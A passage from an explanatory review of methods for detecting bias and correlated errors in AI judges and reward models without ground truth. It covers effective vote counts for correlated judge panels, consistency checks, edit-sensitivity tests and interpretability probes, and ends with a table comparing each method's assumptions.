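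Random choice underestimates how often unrelated models would agree on a wrong answer, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If two such models each chose the most tempting wrong option 70 percent of the time and split the rest evenly between two others, they would agree 53.5 percent of the time when both were wrong. But if the same wrong option tempts all the judges, the independence assumption fails, whatever the cause.

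Later studies find the same problem in other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, whereas the correlation for human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

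For panels of judges, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such correlations into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges from seven model families classified how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and Kohli checked their answers against the majority view of 100 people. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes. If the correlation stayed the same, no number of additional judges could raise this above 2.6.

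The panel was right 72 percent of the time. Kohli estimates that judges with the same individual error rates would have reached 94 percent if their errors had been independent. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1 percent of items, compared with about 0.02 percent expected under independence. Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than a simple vote on this dataset, and across four datasets it never closed more than about a tenth of the gap.

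Some of the apparent errors may be cases where people disagreed. But the panel was worth only 2.0 votes on RewardBench, where the answers are more clear-cut. Asking the judges to reason before answering also made their errors more alike.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that adding judges may never eliminate the errors in their combined verdict. In their example, every judge does better than chance, but on some items the judges tend to give the same answer, and occasionally that answer is wrong. A method that assumes the judges are independent treats this agreement as overwhelming evidence, so its error rate stays above a fixed level however many judges there are. A method that accounts for the pattern of dependence approaches perfect accuracy as judges are added. On three real tasks, modelling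 the dependence improved on the classical methods.

Such a model needs its own assumption about the form of the dependence. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that, without any restriction, a panel's votes are compatible with every true pass rate from 0 to 100 percent. The votes might follow the same distribution for correct and incorrect answers, in which case they contain no information about which is which.

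Outside checks can narrow the range for the share of correct answers without assuming that the judges' errors are independent. Suppose the judges unanimously accept 40 percent of answers, and experts establish that at least 90 percent of those are correct. Then at least 36 percent of all answers are correct. If the judges unanimously reject another 30 percent, and experts establish that at least 95 percent of those are wrong, then at most 71.5 percent of all answers can be correct. Both bounds assume the experts are right.

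A different kind of measurement, such as the diagnoses Obermeyer and colleagues used, may be more useful than another judge because its errors are more likely to have different causes from the first judge's.

### Contradictions

Some mistakes can be detected without a reference answer because a judge or model contradicts itself. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for rules that correct answers must obey, even when nobody knows the correct answers. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50 percent chance of surviving the group stage. A violation proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, but doesn't show which one.

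"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" reports inconsistent judgments even from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than people. In positions where turning or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game, doing so changed the program's evaluation by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1 in 0.6 percent of cases. The paper also tested GPT-3.5 on bail decisions for 1,560 defendants. For 78 of them, GPT-3.5 refused bail but would have granted it if the defendant's criminal record had been worse.

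Passing consistency checks is weak evidence of accuracy, as Fluri and colleagues acknowledge. A judge that adds one point to every long answer and picks the higher total is biased, but its preferences are consistent because it will never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A consistency check could catch this bias only with a rule that length must not matter, such as requiring equal scores for a long and a short version of the same content. That rule rests on the same assumption as Xu and colleagues' paired versions.

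Real judges do produce cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports them in 4.7 percent of testable cases for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5. GPT-4o is the most consistent of the three by this measure, but it could still have the largest bias. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), between 33 and 50 percent of documents had at least one cycle among a judge's comparisons of eight summaries. Rearranging the rankings to remove the cycles did not reliably bring them closer to human judgements.

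Disagreement between two graders also sets a limit on their accuracy. If they disagree on 20 percent of yes-or-no questions, one of them is wrong each time, so they cannot both be more than 90 percent accurate. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) uses this kind of reasoning to raise an alarm when no possible answer key would make every grader accurate enough. Two graders that make identical errors would never trigger the alarm.

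Removing contradictions can even make answers less accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of making related forecasts from GPT-5.1 agree. It measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened, so lower is better.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in contradictions |
|---|---|---|
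| A language model reconciles the forecasts without further training | +4.0% | −100% |
| A formula moves the forecasts to the nearest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| A trained model reconciles them using the forecaster's reasoning | −9.3% | −83% to −86% |

The first method removed every contradiction but made the forecasts worse. The most accurate method left some contradictions in place. Yuan and colleagues had trained it partly on questions with known outcomes, so it learned from ground truth as well as from consistency.

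### Whether a judge notices what matters

Most tests of judges change something irrelevant, such as the format of an answer, and check that the verdict stays the same. A judge that gives every answer the same verdict would pass all of these tests. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a test in which a small edit changes the correct verdict, so the judge's verdict should change too.

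The researchers asked seven judges whether scientific claims went further than the evidence. Harmless edits to the claims changed only the wording. Other edits widened a claim's scope, such as from one river basin to all basins, or made it more emphatic, such as by removing "may". Human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict. The researchers asked each judge for a graded score and set the cut-off themselves, so that they could compare the judges at a similar level of stability.

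Verdicts stayed the same after 94.5 percent of harmless edits but changed after only 31.9 percent of meaningful ones. All seven judges detected edits that widened a claim more often than edits that made it more emphatic, by an average of 12 percentage points. Training against such a judge would do little to discourage overconfident wording. The test can't reveal changes that the annotators misjudge, because their decisions stand in for ground truth.

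The same researchers also examined whether five public datasets of labelled answers can validate a judge. A simple program that looked only at surface features reproduced 55 to 67 percent of the labels, where guessing would give about 50 percent. The designers of RewardBench tried to control for length by making preferred answers no longer than rejected ones, so the shorter answer was correct in 59.7 percent of pairs, which helps judges that favour brevity. A judge can therefore agree with the labels partly because of its biases, though the labels aren't necessarily wrong, since some surface features may accompany quality.

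### Looking for the bias inside a model

Researchers can also look for a bias in a model's internal activity. *SteerRM* (2026) describes a method for reward models that uses pairs of answers in different formats and a sparse autoencoder to find features that respond to format, then suppresses those features. Like the paired versions used by Xu and colleagues, this method assumes that the two answers don't differ in any way that affects their quality.

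When researchers compare existing answers instead, they may find a feature that tracks something other than what they were looking for. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla (2026) found features in Llama-3.1-8B that seemed to separate good reasoning from bad, but most of the separation reflected whether a solution was complete. Of the good solutions, 99 percent ended with a boxed answer, compared with 69 percent of the bad ones.

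An experiment from November 2026 shows how hard such ambiguities are to resolve. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) examines a method that traces social bias to attention heads, small components that move information between words in a language model. Researchers using this method ask a model questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. They label a reply unfair if it picks a group and fair if it declines to pick one, then look for heads that contribute more to the unfair replies.

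In Qwen-2.5-7B, the heads that scored highly for unfair replies were almost exactly those that scored highly for short replies. Across the heads, unfairness and length had a correlation of −0.95, so the method seemed to have found heads for brevity. Alam tested this by asking for brief or detailed replies to the same questions. Among the brief replies, length explained only 1 percent of the variation in the heads' score, which ruled out brevity as the explanation.

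The experiment did not establish that the heads represent bias, though. In 59 of the 60 brief replies, the reply named a social group if it was labeled "unfair" and named none if it was labeled "fair". The heads might respond to unfairness or only to the names of groups, and further analysis of the same replies could not determine which. Switching off the heads did not make unfair replies less common in either of the two models Alam studied. The test could detect an effect of this kind, because switching off a set of heads linked to fair replies destroyed the models' tendency to decline.

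Even a successful experiment on a model's internals may be consistent with more than one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) finds that many incompatible accounts of how a small network computes a logical function pass the same causal tests. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, where circuits with different structures performed the same function. Developers who remove one circuit may therefore leave the behaviour intact. Researchers could also check the findings of Anthropic's blind audit against the aim planted in the model, but they have no known answer to check against when a bias arose in ordinary training.

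### Methods and their assumptions

The table compares the methods by what they assume, what they can find if the assumption holds, and what they miss even then.

| Method | Assumption in place of ground truth | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting for a feature such as elaboration | Quality is unrelated to the feature | A bias towards that feature | Biases towards features nobody listed |
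| Writing the same content in two versions | Both versions are equally good | The size of the bias towards the feature that differs | Biases towards other features |
| Checking against a few trusted labels | The labels are free of the bias in question | Whether a correction helps or harms | Small effects, and biases outside the labelled cases |
| Swapping the order of answers | Order does not affect quality | Position bias | Any bias that stays with the answer |
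| Comparing several raters | Their errors are independent, and most raters beat chance | Each rater's error rates | Errors common to all the raters |
| Adding a second kind of measurement | Its errors have different causes | Errors that affect only one measure | Errors that affect both |
| Checking for contradictions | Correct answers obey the chosen rule | Proof that at least one answer is wrong | A bias that obeys the rule |
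| Making edits that should change the verdict | Annotators know which edits matter | Changes the judge fails to notice | Changes that nobody tests |
| Looking inside the model | The internal pattern represents the bias, not something that accompanies it | Components to test by experiment | Other components that produce the same behaviour |
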